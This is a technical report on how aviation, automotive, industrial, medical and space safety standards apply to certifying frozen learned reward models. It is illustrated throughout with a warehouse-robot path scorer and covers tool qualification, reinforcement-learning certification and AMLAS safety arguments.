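Issue 02 also covers only Level 1 and Level 2 systems. A Level 1 system assists a person, who makes the decisions and carries them out. A Level 2 system can choose and perform actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. Level 3 systems act under remote monitoring or without any human involvement. A reward model that ranked routes for a pilot to choose from would fall under Level 1. A machine that always took the highest-scoring route with nobody watching, as the warehouse robot does, would be at Level 3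 and so not covered. The proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) put out for comment until 12 August 2026, would extend the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning.

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA warns that following it does not guarantee approval. EASA applies the paper's objectives to individual projects through special conditions and certification review items, which formally record how an applicant will deal with an issue that the ordinary rules do not cover. Similarly, the UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* draws on EASA's framework because the current specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

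EASA has also started to turn the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications and acceptable means of compliance for trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the notice covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. An NPA is a draft for consultation, so nobody has to comply with it yet.

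### The draft standard ED-324 / ARP6983

The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE) that would fill the gap it identified in 2021. The first edition will cover only models that are trained offline with supervised learning and do not adapt in service, which would include a frozen reward model.

The draft treats one or more models, together with the data processing needed to run them, as a single machine learning constituent. For the warehouse robot, the constituent would include the code that turns sensor readings into the scorer's inputs, so developers could not present excellent results for the weights while leaving out a faulty unit conversion. The constituent's requirements come from conventional system and safety processes. The new standard covers its development, and the existing software and hardware standards cover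 its implementation.

The committee set the upper limit at DAL C for aircraft. Air traffic management uses separate scales for software, and the August 2025 draft went up to software assurance level (SWAL) 2 and assurance level (AL) 3. EASA's Issue 02 excludes both levels, so a ground system could fall within the scope of the standard and still be too critical for EASA to accept under its present guidance.

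Publication of ED-324 has slipped. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's June 2026 annual report (EUROCAE, 2026) still listed the standard as under development, and the page for *WG-114*, the EUROCAE working group responsible, gives a target of 31 December 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026), a preprint from October 2026, describes ED-324 as still a draft, so developers cannot yet claim compliance with a finished version.

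The committee's slides equate safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some error. This works only if the thresholds are derived from the harm that errors could cause. The scorer in the first section's example ordered 96.9% of pairs correctly, so it would pass a 95% threshold for pairwise accuracy, but it still sent the robot down the dangerous path.

### The FAA's case-by-case route

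The FAA has concentrated on individual applications. In one early case, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to replace a computationally intensive algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose this function for a trial because the pilot always makes the decision, which kept the software at DAL D.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company submitted a white paper covering the network's design, intended use and ODD, the origin and preparation of the training data, the training procedure, and test results against the requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, the FAA's document for settling novel certification questions. Being only part of a larger piece of software did not exempt the network from any of the usual assurance.

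The case shows that a frozen neural network can get through the existing process, though at a low level and with a person between its output and any action. Because the network approximated an existing algorithm, the developers could calculate the right answer for as many test inputs as they wanted, which developers of reward models usually can't do. For the warehouse scorer, each right answer is a human judgement that costs money.

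In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and then provide evidence from the deployed system:

- Precision is how closely the model's output agrees with the expected output in the data.
- Behaviour covers what the model does both inside and outside its ODD.
- Expected error is a statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions.
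- Level of confidence is a statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is.
- Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- Data completeness means that the data cover the whole range of valid inputs.

Comparisons do not determine a reward model's absolute scores, so precision would have to mean agreement on the order of outputs. Sensitivity needs a similar change, since moving a path by two centimetres matters only if it changes the order, for example by making that path rank above a safer one.

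### NASA's list of evidence

Agogino and colleagues wrote their study partly to inform the FAA. It concentrates on static feedforward networks, in which information flows only from input to output, trained offline by supervised learning. The study groups its evidence under six subjects. This evidence has to support the claims that a learned component contributes correctly to the aircraft's functions and that it does not cause or contribute to failure conditions that could lead to harm.

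The *operating context* includes an ODD that developers have checked for completeness. They should identify edge cases, where one parameter reaches its limit, and corner cases, where a combination of parameters does. They should also find singularities, which are inputs inside the ODD where the model need not be robust. An exact tie between two good paths could count as a singularity for the warehouse scorer.

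*Requirements* should be complete, correct, consistent, realisable and verifiable. They are consistent if a system can meet them all for at least some inputs, and realisable if it can do so for any input the environment may produce. Suppose the robot must always choose one of the 64 paths and must never choose a path through an occupied aisle. These requirements are consistent because the robot can meet both when at least one path is clear, but they are not realisable because all 64 paths may run through occupied aisles. Developers can use formal tools to find such conflicts before training, and could fix this one by allowing the robot to stand still.

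The *data* should be representative, relevant, complete and accurate. Agogino and colleagues also discuss balance, which can conflict with being representative. If 1 in 200 of the planner's paths is dangerous, a representative set of 10,000 paths would contain only about 50 dangerous ones, so developers might train on a set in which half are dangerous. That set would be balanced but biased, and Agogino and colleagues accept such bias as useful for training classifiers. The test set would have to keep the natural proportions in order to estimate the error rate in service. But they also expect training and test data to come from the same distribution, so the developers would have to account for the mismatch when comparing training and test results.

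For *performance*, developers must show that their measures suit the problem and follow from the requirements of the larger system. They must then meet those measures with the model during development, the finished model, and the executable version prepared for the target hardware. Agogino and colleagues acknowledge that common performance measures are hard to relate to safety objectives.

Evidence about the *architecture* covers the design of the network and the parts around it. A runtime monitor can check whether inputs lie within the ODD and switch to a simpler, well-assured function if they do not. The monitor must not disturb the system it monitors. In the warehouse, it might stop the robot whenever more people are in view than in any training example.

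For *verification*, the study describes random testing as insufficient for a well-trained component, because failures may be rare and concentrated in unusual situations. It suggests adding tests at the extremes of the operational design domain (ODD) and adaptive stress testing, in which a learning algorithm disturbs a simulated environment to provoke failures.

The list is useful for finding omissions, but Agogino and colleagues leave open how much evidence would be enough for a component of a given criticality. An assessor could use their study to ask for a representative test set, but not to decide whether 10,000 paths were enough.

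### Cars

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main functional safety standard. Engineers assign each hazardous event an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D (the strictest), based on how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver or others could avoid it. Like DO-178C, the standard relies on traceable software requirements. Its second edition, from 2018, has no specific method for learned weights.

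ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error, but a reward model can rank a dangerous path first while its hardware and code work exactly as intended. ISO 21448 (2022), on the *safety of the intended functionality*, covers such hazards. In its terms, a functional insufficiency is a weakness in the specification or performance of a function, and a triggering condition is a situation that exposes the weakness. If the warehouse scorer overrates paths across freshly polished floors, the overrating is the insufficiency and the polished floor is the triggering condition.

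ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The developers reduce the risk in the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This standard fits reward models better than ISO 26262 does. Testing to it still looks difficult, because a planner may give the reward model 64 paths to score for every job, and any of them could contain a triggering condition that the test engineers did not find.

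ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, connects both standards to AI. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish sooner than a full international standard and must later revise, convert or withdraw. The document deals mainly with machine learning. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI element from those for the vehicle, manage the data through its own life cycle, verify the element, and present the results in an assurance argument. They also plan how to monitor the element after release.

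UL 4600 applies to autonomous products such as cars without a human driver. Its first edition appeared in 2020, before the other two documents on learned functions in cars. A developer must write a safety case for the whole product, and someone independent must assess it. The standard lists many subjects the case must address, including machine learning, but does not prescribe a technology or set a pass mark for road safety. Two companies could therefore conform with very different evidence, and comparing them would require reading their safety cases.

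ISO 26262 lets car makers split a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent elements and assign a lower level to one or both, which EASA does not allow inside a learned component. In one permitted split of an ASIL D requirement, one element carries the full level D and the other needs only ordinary quality management. A developer could assign level D to a conventional obstacle detector with its own brake control, and quality management to a learned scorer. The scorer would then be far easier to approve, but only because the safety argument would no longer rely on it. The developer would have to show that no shared sensor, power supply or computer could disable both elements.

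### Industrial machinery

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and other sectors have built their own standards on it. Its safety integrity levels (SILs) run from 1 to 4. The 2010 edition contains almost nothing about learned models. It advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, but that entry covers programs that repair or work around faults during operation, not frozen networks that perform a safety function.

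ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI in general. It classifies an application by its usage level, which describes how the system uses AI, and by how well engineers can assure the technology.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | The warehouse scorer |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety function, and can make its decisions automatically | Its choice of path is what keeps the robot away from people |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make such decisions | It only warns engineers when its scores look unusual |
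| B1 and B2 | Used only during development, with the same distinction | It trains or checks another system and stays out of the robot |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | It chooses paths, and a separate system stops the robot before it hits anyone |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | It chooses only the order in which parked robots recharge |

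Even at Level C, the AI can have a large effect on the safety function. Suppose the separate stopping system fails once in every 1,000 times the robot needs it. If the robot needs it once a year, a collision should happen about once in 1,000 robot-years. If a bad scorer sent the robot towards people once a day, a collision would happen about once in 2.7 robot-years (1,000 divided by 365), even though the stopping system was as reliable as before. An assessor therefore needs a limit on how often the scorer makes the robot need the stopping system, even if the scorer has no integrity level.

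The technology classes run from I to III. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology does not fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify other methods that give it the necessary properties. For Class III, they know of no adequate set of methods. A small decision tree that a reviewer can read in full might belong in Class I. A frozen reward model with a narrow ODD and a few named inputs could plausibly reach Class II. If a scorer built on a large language model performed a safety function at level A1, it would be hard to justify placing it in Class I or II instead of Class III.

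TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO/IEC TS 22440, still in preparation in 2025, would turn the report's approach into requirements, with further parts for guidance and examples.

### Medical devices and spacecraft

For medical devices, the usual standards are ISO 14971 for risk management and IEC 62304 for the software life cycle. IEC 62304 puts software in class A, B or C, where C means that a failure could contribute to death or serious injury. It has no separate process for learned weights, so manufacturers combine it with clinical evidence and regulators' guidance on AI. The FDA authorises the device for a stated use. A reward model inside the device would be one part of the submission, and the predetermined change control plan described in the previous section could cover later versions of the model.

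The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) published a machine learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, in November 2024. The handbook advises engineers on developing and verifying learned functions for space missions. ECSS handbooks are not binding by themselves, and a project's requirements come from ECSS standards and the customer's contract.

### Approval of a component or of a whole system

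IEC 61508 offers the clearest route to certifying a component. Certification bodies already issue certificates for sensors, controllers and operating systems, each with a safety manual that states the conditions of use. ISO 26262 has a related arrangement, the *safety element out of context*, in which the supplier develops a part against assumed requirements and the car maker later checks whether those assumptions hold in the vehicle. In US aviation, the FAA can approve equipment under a technical standard order, but installing it in an aircraft needs separate approval. The issue paper for the Collins network applied to several of these orders, so the approved article would be the equipment that contains the network.

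ISO 21448 and UL 4600 concern the behaviour of the whole vehicle or product. ISO/PAS 8800 and the aviation documents set detailed expectations for the learned component, but the resulting evidence contributes to the approval of the system that contains the component. TR 5469 and the ECSS handbook only give advice.

A supplier of frozen reward models could therefore seek an assessment based on assumed conditions and state those conditions in a manual. One condition would have to specify the planner, because the assessment would not cover an installation with a different one.

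| Document | Legal force | Current status | Learning types covered | Evidence demanded | Highest integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Published standards and specifications** | | | | | |
| DO-178C | Voluntary; aviation authorities accept it as a way to comply | Published 2011 | None specifically | Traceable requirements, code and tests | DAL A |
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary | Second edition 2018 | None specifically | Hazard analysis, traceable requirements, tests | ASIL D |
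| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Published 2022 | Any | Analysis and testing of known and unknown hazardous scenarios | Sets none |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Published 2024 | Mainly machine learning | Requirements, data and test evidence in an assurance argument | Uses ASILs from ISO 26262 |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | First edition 2020, since revised | Any | Independently assessed safety case | Sets none |
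| IEC 61508 | Voluntary; basis for sector standards | Second edition 2010 | None specifically | Safety life cycle, failure rates, software methods | SIL 4 |
| IEC 62304 | Voluntary; medical regulators recognise it | Published 2006, amended 2015 | None specifically | Software life-cycle and risk records | Class C |
| **Guidance** | | | | | |
| EASA Issue 02 | None by itself; EASA applies it project by project | Published 2024; Issue 03 proposed June 2026 | Supervised, with initial objectives for unsupervised | Requirements, ODD, data quality, generalisation, robustness | DAL C supervised; DAL D unsupervised |
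| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | None | Published 2024 | Any AI | Suggests methods by usage level and technology class | Sets none |
| ECSS handbook | None by itself | Published 2024 | Machine learning | Advice on development and verification | Sets none |
| **Drafts** | | | | | |
| NPA 2025-07 | None until adopted | Proposed November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised | AI assurance, human factors, ethics | Limited by autonomy, to AI Levels 1 and 2 |
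| ED-324 / ARP6983 | None until authorities recognise it | Draft in October 2026; target 31 December 2026 | Offline supervised | Data, model and implementation evidence for the constituent | DAL C |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Voluntary once published | In preparation in 2025 | AI in safety-related systems | Requirements that build on TR 5469 | Not final |

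## Whether a reward model counts as product, tool or test judge

The integrity levels in the previous section apply to parts of a product, but many reward models are never part of one. The warehouse company could install its scorer in the robot to choose paths. It could use the scorer in a data centre to train a policy that plans paths, and ship only the policy. Or it could use the scorer to grade recordings of simulated jobs and decide whether a finished policy passes its tests. The weights could be identical in all three cases, but an error in the scorer would affect the warehouse in a different way in each, so the company's duties would differ.

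DO-178C, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 have rules for software in a product and for the tools engineers use to develop and test it, but they do not mention reward models. The classification below applies those rules to reward models, and an authority could classify a particular model differently.

### A reward model that runs in the product

IEC 61508 defines an offline support tool as software that supports development and cannot directly influence the safety-related system at run time. A scorer that the robot uses on every job does influence that system, so it is a component and needs its own entry in the hazard analysis.

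A separate stopping system could again justify a low integrity level for a scorer that only picks paths. If the scorer instead filters out dangerous paths, and nothing else would prevent a collision, it performs a safety function and the severity of the collision determines its integrity level. A filter also needs a cut-off, such as the score for standing still, because comparison data alone cannot supply one.

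A scorer can contribute to an accident without choosing or rejecting anything. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case, describes a frozen policy that recommends clearances to a human controller, who decides whether to issue them. A second network, the critic, estimates how much future reward the policy can expect, and the controller can see this estimate as a live signal of confidence. If the critic gave a high estimate in unfamiliar traffic, the controller might accept a bad clearance, so the hazard analysis would have to cover the critic as well as the policy. Because the critic learned from the rewards used in training, it would also reproduce any error in them.

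### A reward model that trains the policy

During training, the policy proposes a path, the reward model scores it, and the training program adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring paths more likely. After many repetitions, the developers ship the policy without the reward model. If the reward model overrated paths that block fire exits, the policy will have learned to choose those paths.

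A faulty compiler can put errors into a product in the same way, and aviation deals with this through tool qualification. Qualification is meant to ensure that a tool gives at least as much confidence as the processes it eliminates, reduces or automates, according to DO-178C as quoted in *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a paper from the testing-tool maker LDRA. A reward model automates the work of people who would otherwise judge every path in training, so the natural benchmark is how reliably they would have judged the same paths.

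DO-178C sorts tools by three criteria:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool could fail to detect an error, and the developers also use its results to justify dropping or reducing other checks.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could fail to detect an error, and the developers claim credit only for the check that it performs.

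The criterion and the software's development assurance level (DAL) together determine which of five tool qualification levels (TQLs) applies, with TQL-1 the strictest. A companion document, DO-330, lists the objectives for each level.

| | DAL A | DAL B | DAL C | DAL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

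Whether criterion 1 covers a reward model is debatable. The model outputs only scores, which don't go into the robot. The robot receives the policy's weights, which the training program produces. However, DO-330 counts a functional part of a program as a tool if it helps produce another program, and a reward model inside a training program fits that description quite well. It is safer to treat the reward model and the training program as one criterion 1 tool, since an error in either can end up in the policy. In *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development*, Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues (2023) reviewed the tool classification against machine-learning workflows and proposed extending the criteria to tools that manage data and train models, which suggests that the present wording does not fit such tools well.

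On this reading, a reward model that trained a DAL C policy would need TQL-3. *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013) explains how DO-330 divides the work between the tool's user and its developer. The user writes operational requirements, which state what the development process needs from the tool. The developer refines these into detailed requirements, builds the tool and tests it. The user then installs it and checks that it meets the project's needs in the environment where it will run. For the warehouse scorer, an operational requirement might limit how often it severely overrates the paths that a policy produces during training.

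For a learned model, only the user's part of tool qualification looks feasible. Even TQL-4 requires the developer to write detailed requirements that describe everything the tool does, and to verify that the tool complies with them. According to Pothon, the committee based DO-330 on DO-178, so a company that moved its reward model from the robot to the data centre would still face the traceability gap.

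Qualification also applies only to a particular user's context, so a reward model qualified for one project would not automatically be qualified for the next. If a supplier sells a tool without the necessary development records, DO-330 lets the applicant add the missing data. For a purchased reward model, this could mean relabelling a sample of the training comparisons, if the supplier releases them.

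### A reward model that grades test results

Suppose the company simulates a million jobs to test a new policy. Nobody can watch that many recordings, so the reward model grades them, failing any job in which it gives the robot's path a lower score than standing still. In this role, the reward model can miss an error in the policy but cannot introduce one.

The criterion depends on what the company uses the result to claim. If it claims only that it has checked the recordings for dangerous paths, criterion 3 applies. If it also uses a clean result to justify skipping the tests with dummies in real aisles, criterion 2 applies. Pothon explains that DO-178C relies on successive checks to catch errors, and that a criterion 2 tool in effect removes one of them. That is why the tool needs TQL-4 instead of TQL-5 for software at DAL A or B. An applicant who cannot assemble the records for TQL-4 may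 still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but can then claim credit only for the check the tool performs.

EASA limits supervised learning to DAL C, so a reward model that graded such a component would need TQL-5 under either criterion. TQL-5 is the easiest level for a learned model to meet because it depends mainly on the user's operational requirements and tests against them, and does not require an explanation of how the tool works internally.

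These tests can still mislead if the company used the same reward model to train the policy. Suppose the model misses 5% of dangerous paths from the old planner, and the new policy drives dangerously in 2,000 of the million jobs. An assessor would expect the model to catch about 1,900 of them. But training rewarded the policy for paths that this model scores highly, so the model may overrate most of the dangerous paths that remain. If it overrates 1,900 of the 2,000, it will flag only 100, and the policy will look 20 times safer than it is. The company should therefore have people label a sample of the new policy's own paths and measure the miss rate on those. It should also use a different model as the judge, preferably one trained on different data.

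### The equivalent rules for cars and machinery

Part 8 of ISO 26262 bases its rules for tools on two ratings. *Tool impact* is TI1 if engineers can argue that a malfunctioning tool could neither introduce an error into a safety-related item nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. A reward model that trains or grades a safety-related policy is TI2. *Tool error detection* is TD1 if there is high confidence that the development process will prevent or detect the tool's erroneous output, TD2 if confidence is medium, and TD3 in all other cases.

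The two ratings together give a tool confidence level (TCL). A TI1 tool always gets TCL1, while a TI2 tool gets TCL1 with TD1, TCL2 with TD2 and TCL3 with TD3. TCL1 tools need no qualification. Engineers can qualify the others through evidence from past use, an evaluation of how the tool's makers developed it, validation of the tool, or development under a safety standard. The standard favours the last two for tools used on the most critical items.

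Engineers should count any wrong ranking from a reward model as erroneous output, even if the model's code works as intended. If the model ranked a dangerous path first, the policy would learn that ranking whether or not anyone called it a malfunction.

IEC 61508 has three classes of offline support tool. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that can contribute to the safety system's executable code or data. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so its errors can leave a defect undetected but cannot create one. A T3 tool produces output that can contribute to the executable code or data, directly or indirectly. A reward model that grades tests fits T2, while one that trains a policy fits T3 because its scores contribute indirectly to the policy's weights. This classification is clearer than the one in DO-178C because the T3 definition explicitly covers indirect contributions.

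For T2 and T3 tools, IEC 61508 requires documentation that defines the tool's behaviour and the limits on its use, and an assessment of how its failures could affect the software. A T3 tool also needs evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation. If that evidence is unavailable, the developers must have effective measures to control failures that the tool causes in the finished system. This alternative could help a company with a learned reward model, since the company might rely on a separate stopping system in the robot.

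### Whether testing the policy is enough

In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) stated that AI tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. An organisation that relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA offered this as a reference point for other authorities, not a binding rule. Similarly, DO-178C requires developers to qualify an automated tool when they use it to meet an objective without verifying its output, according to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools.

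A developer could conclude that thorough tests of a trained policy make it unnecessary to qualify the reward model used to train it, because the robot runs the tested policy and never receives the reward model's scores. Under ISO 26262, the same reasoning would be an argument for TD1, and therefore for not requiring qualification.

There are good precedents for checking a tool's output instead of qualifying the tool. Aircraft developers often leave a compiler unqualified and test the compiled program. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues applied a similar idea to model checkers, which search a system's possible states for violations of a stated property. Their study for NASA, *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (2017), investigated whether a model checker could output a certificate of its proof for a separate program to check. Developers would then qualify that program instead of the model checker.

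The inference is strongest when verification is complete. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, distinguish tabular methods, which store what they learn in a table, from approximate ones such as neural networks. If the warehouse floor were a grid of 400 squares and the robot could face 8 directions, a tabular policy would need 3,200 entries. Reviewers could check them all, and anything bad the policy had learned from the reward model would show up as a wrong entry. A neural network that receives ten measurements with 100 possible values each has 10²⁰ possible inputs. At their two highest levels of criticality, Ribeiro and colleagues would limit approximate methods to combinations of states and actions that the applicant has already tested. This restriction would make "fully verified" accurate but remove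 most of the reason for using a neural network.

For most neural policies, then, "fully" is too strong. If a fault appears in 1 of every 100,000 jobs, a test of 10,000 random jobs has about a 10% chance of including it. Compiled programs have rare faults too, but their testers can see which parts of the code no test has run. Testers can learn much less about which behaviour remains untested by measuring coverage of a network's weights.

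The verification may not be independent either, even if people do the grading. Suppose the people who compared paths for the reward model had instructions that did not mention fire exits. If the testers follow the same instructions, they will pass a policy that blocks the exits.

Developers also need written requirements to test against, and they often use a reward model because nobody could write down everything they wanted. The company can easily write a test for collisions. A test for driving without startling or crowding people would be harder to write, and the reward model's scores may be the company's only evidence that the policy drives this way. The inference could therefore hold for collisions but fail for crowding. A sensible approach would be to list the properties the policy must have and require evidence about the reward model for each one that the policy's tests do not independently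 cover.

Testing the reward model is worthwhile even where nobody has to qualify it. Training tends to push a policy towards outputs that its reward model overrates, so testers can use a list of the reward model's known errors to see where the policy is most likely to fail.

### How regulators and researchers approach reinforcement learning

EASA describes Proposed Issue 03, the June 2026 draft that adds reinforcement learning, as the last concept paper planned under its AI roadmap, and says it will consolidate the guidance afterwards. The comment period for NPA 2025-07, the separate draft rules for supervised and unsupervised learning, closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A company that trains an aviation policy against a reward model can therefore consult proposed guidance, but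 there are no finished European rules for that kind of training.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, reports that EASA accepts that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system's behaviour. EASA instead aims to limit and manage the uncertainty within declared operating conditions. If this summary is right, a developer could hardly claim that testing had literally "fully" verified a neural policy, and would have to agree with EASA on what counts as full verification.

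In 2024, Ribeiro and colleagues at Delft University of Technology proposed a certification framework for reinforcement learning. They assign each application a level from A (the strictest) to D, based on how critical it is and how much authority the policy has relative to its human user. Their requirements cover the learning algorithm, the training environment, the agent that the policy controls, its actions, hazards, and later updates. At level D, the applicant need only declare that the training environment fairly represents the real one, while at level A the policy must be trained in a safe real environment or a highly faithful simulation.

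Ribeiro and colleagues describe reward as what the algorithm learns to maximise, but none of the six areas is devoted to the reward function. Their rules on actions would catch some of the damage from a bad reward function. At level B, the applicant must show that in the most common situations the policy takes no forbidden actions and does not pass through temporary bad states to reach a better one. But somebody has to list the forbidden actions first, so a warehouse policy that blocked fire exits could pass every check if nobody had thought to forbid it.

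A seven-step US process, developed with Army funding, gives rewards a more prominent place. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, slides published by the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC). The third step covers reward functions, cost functions and safety requirements together, before training begins. A reward model fits better here than among the training tools, because developers would have to compare what it rewards with the safety requirements. Bragg and Habli (2018) had already warned in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* that the choice of rewards and costs is critical to safety. An overly protective choice could remove much of the benefit of using reinforcement learning, and a lenient one could significantly increase the risk. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*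 (2025) adapts an existing method for building machine-learning safety arguments to reinforcement learning.

The process includes a hazard analysis, which *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail. The analysis builds on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that treats accidents as the result of inadequate control instead of a chain of broken parts. Engineers define the losses they want to prevent, divide the mission into phases, and test the policy in each phase while adding disturbances such as sensor noise, delays and wind. They then change the reward function or the training conditions, and retrain and retest the policy until it meets the safety criteria. The paper does not claim that this gives formal guarantees.

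They demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery drone that had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. In the slides' results, the drone succeeded in every run under baseline conditions, in 90% with a new type of obstacle and in 55% in heavy wind. Adding wind to the training raised success in heavy wind to 95%. This is decent evidence for testing with disturbances, but the improvement came from new training conditions, so it does not show that changing the reward would have worked as well.

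The method would also be harder to use with a learned reward model. Senczyszyn and colleagues note that developers can evaluate a finished policy with separate portions of its reward function. In a hand-written function, one portion might measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, which testers can check independently, but the warehouse scorer gives only one number for each path. If a drone lands too hard, engineers can add a penalty for touchdown speed to a hand-written function. To correct a learned reward model, they would normally have to collect new comparisons and retrain it, which could change its scores for every path. They would then need to retrain the policy. At level A of the Delft proposal, any change to the policy starts a new certification process.

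## How the safety argument for a frozen model is built

The warehouse company may have a hazard analysis, labelled data, test results and a record of how it converted the scorer for the robot. An assessor still needs to see how this material supports a claim about the safety of people in the aisles. Engineers often draw the reasoning as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A *goal* is a claim, such as "the scorer rarely ranks a dangerous path first". A *strategy* explains how the engineers split a claim into smaller ones, *context* gives the conditions under which the claim holds, and an *assumption* is something they accept as true without evidence. *Solutions* are the items of evidence, such as test reports, that support the smallest claims.

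Engineers can reuse a good argument as a pattern, a diagram with blanks for the details of a particular system. This saves work, but Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that copying an argument into an unsuitable setting can be dangerous.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

Paterson and colleagues at the University of York provide argument patterns for learned components as part of a method called AMLAS, which they had earlier published as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). The method's six stages run alongside development. Each stage produces part of the argument, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if a result is bad.

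| Stage | Main input | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it | Comes from the later stages |
| Safety requirements | The allocated requirements | The requirements for the model are a valid translation of them | Expert review or simulation |
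| Data management | The model's safety requirements | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model | A justification of the data requirements; checks of the data against them |
| Model learning | The model's safety requirements; development and internal test data | The developers built the model in a suitable way | Development log; internal test results |
| Verification | The chosen model; its safety requirements; separate verification data | The model meets each requirement on data that played no part in development | Independent tests; proofs where feasible |
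| Deployment | The verified model; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the hardware | The component still meets its requirements inside the product | Hardware checks; integration tests; monitoring arrangements |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a detector that finds stop signs in a self-driving car's video. In scoping, engineers start from the hazard that the car misses a sign and drives into a junction. They decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They also consider how many frames show each sign and how much distance the car needs to brake. The resulting requirements are that the detector must:

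- find any stop sign on the planned route in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of it
- report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames
- place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These requirements would apply equally to a hand-programmed detector. The argument assumes the engineers identified the right requirements for the component, so if they overlooked a hazard, later tests may not cover it.

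In the second stage, engineers turn the requirements into measurements of a model. They need at least one requirement for performance and one for robustness. The example uses mean average precision, a common score for object detectors that combines missed objects, false detections and errors in position. The detector must score at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare.

This is the weakest step in the example. Paterson and colleagues say that a single threshold can rarely represent safety. A detector could average 0.90 and still miss one sign, half covered by a branch, in every frame. They do, however, ask developers to justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies the three original requirements. Pairwise accuracy would be a similarly poor choice for the warehouse scorer.

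Data management covers the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. In the stop-sign example, the images came from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the developers remove images of signs that British roads don't have. They also find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones.

For a reward model, accuracy is the hardest property to establish because each label is somebody's judgement. In a skin-cancer example from *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, at least three experts check each image and label it cancerous if in doubt. The company could adapt this rule by marking a path as dangerous whenever its labellers disagree.

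In the model learning stage, the developers train and tune the model on the development data and use the internal test data to compare finished candidates. They log their choices, such as the type of network and the starting weights, with a reason for each. If several candidates meet the requirements, they choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections.

A separate team then verifies the chosen model on data that the developers have not used. These data should contain a larger share of difficult but realistic cases than the car would meet in service, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The team can also increase simulated fog until the detector fails its requirement, then compare that level with the thickest fog the car is expected to meet. Difficult cases help find faults, but the warehouse company would still need its test set, with cases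 in their natural proportions, to estimate the failure rate in service.

In the deployment stage, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores weights at lower precision, so the team repeats its verification on that hardware. The team also records what the argument assumes about conditions after release and plans how to detect when an assumption fails. Paterson and colleagues describe a prostate-cancer diagnosis system whose clinical use revealed a hazard its designers had missed. The software could correctly classify a sample as positive while marking too little of the tissue, and the discovery prompted a review of the hazard analysis.

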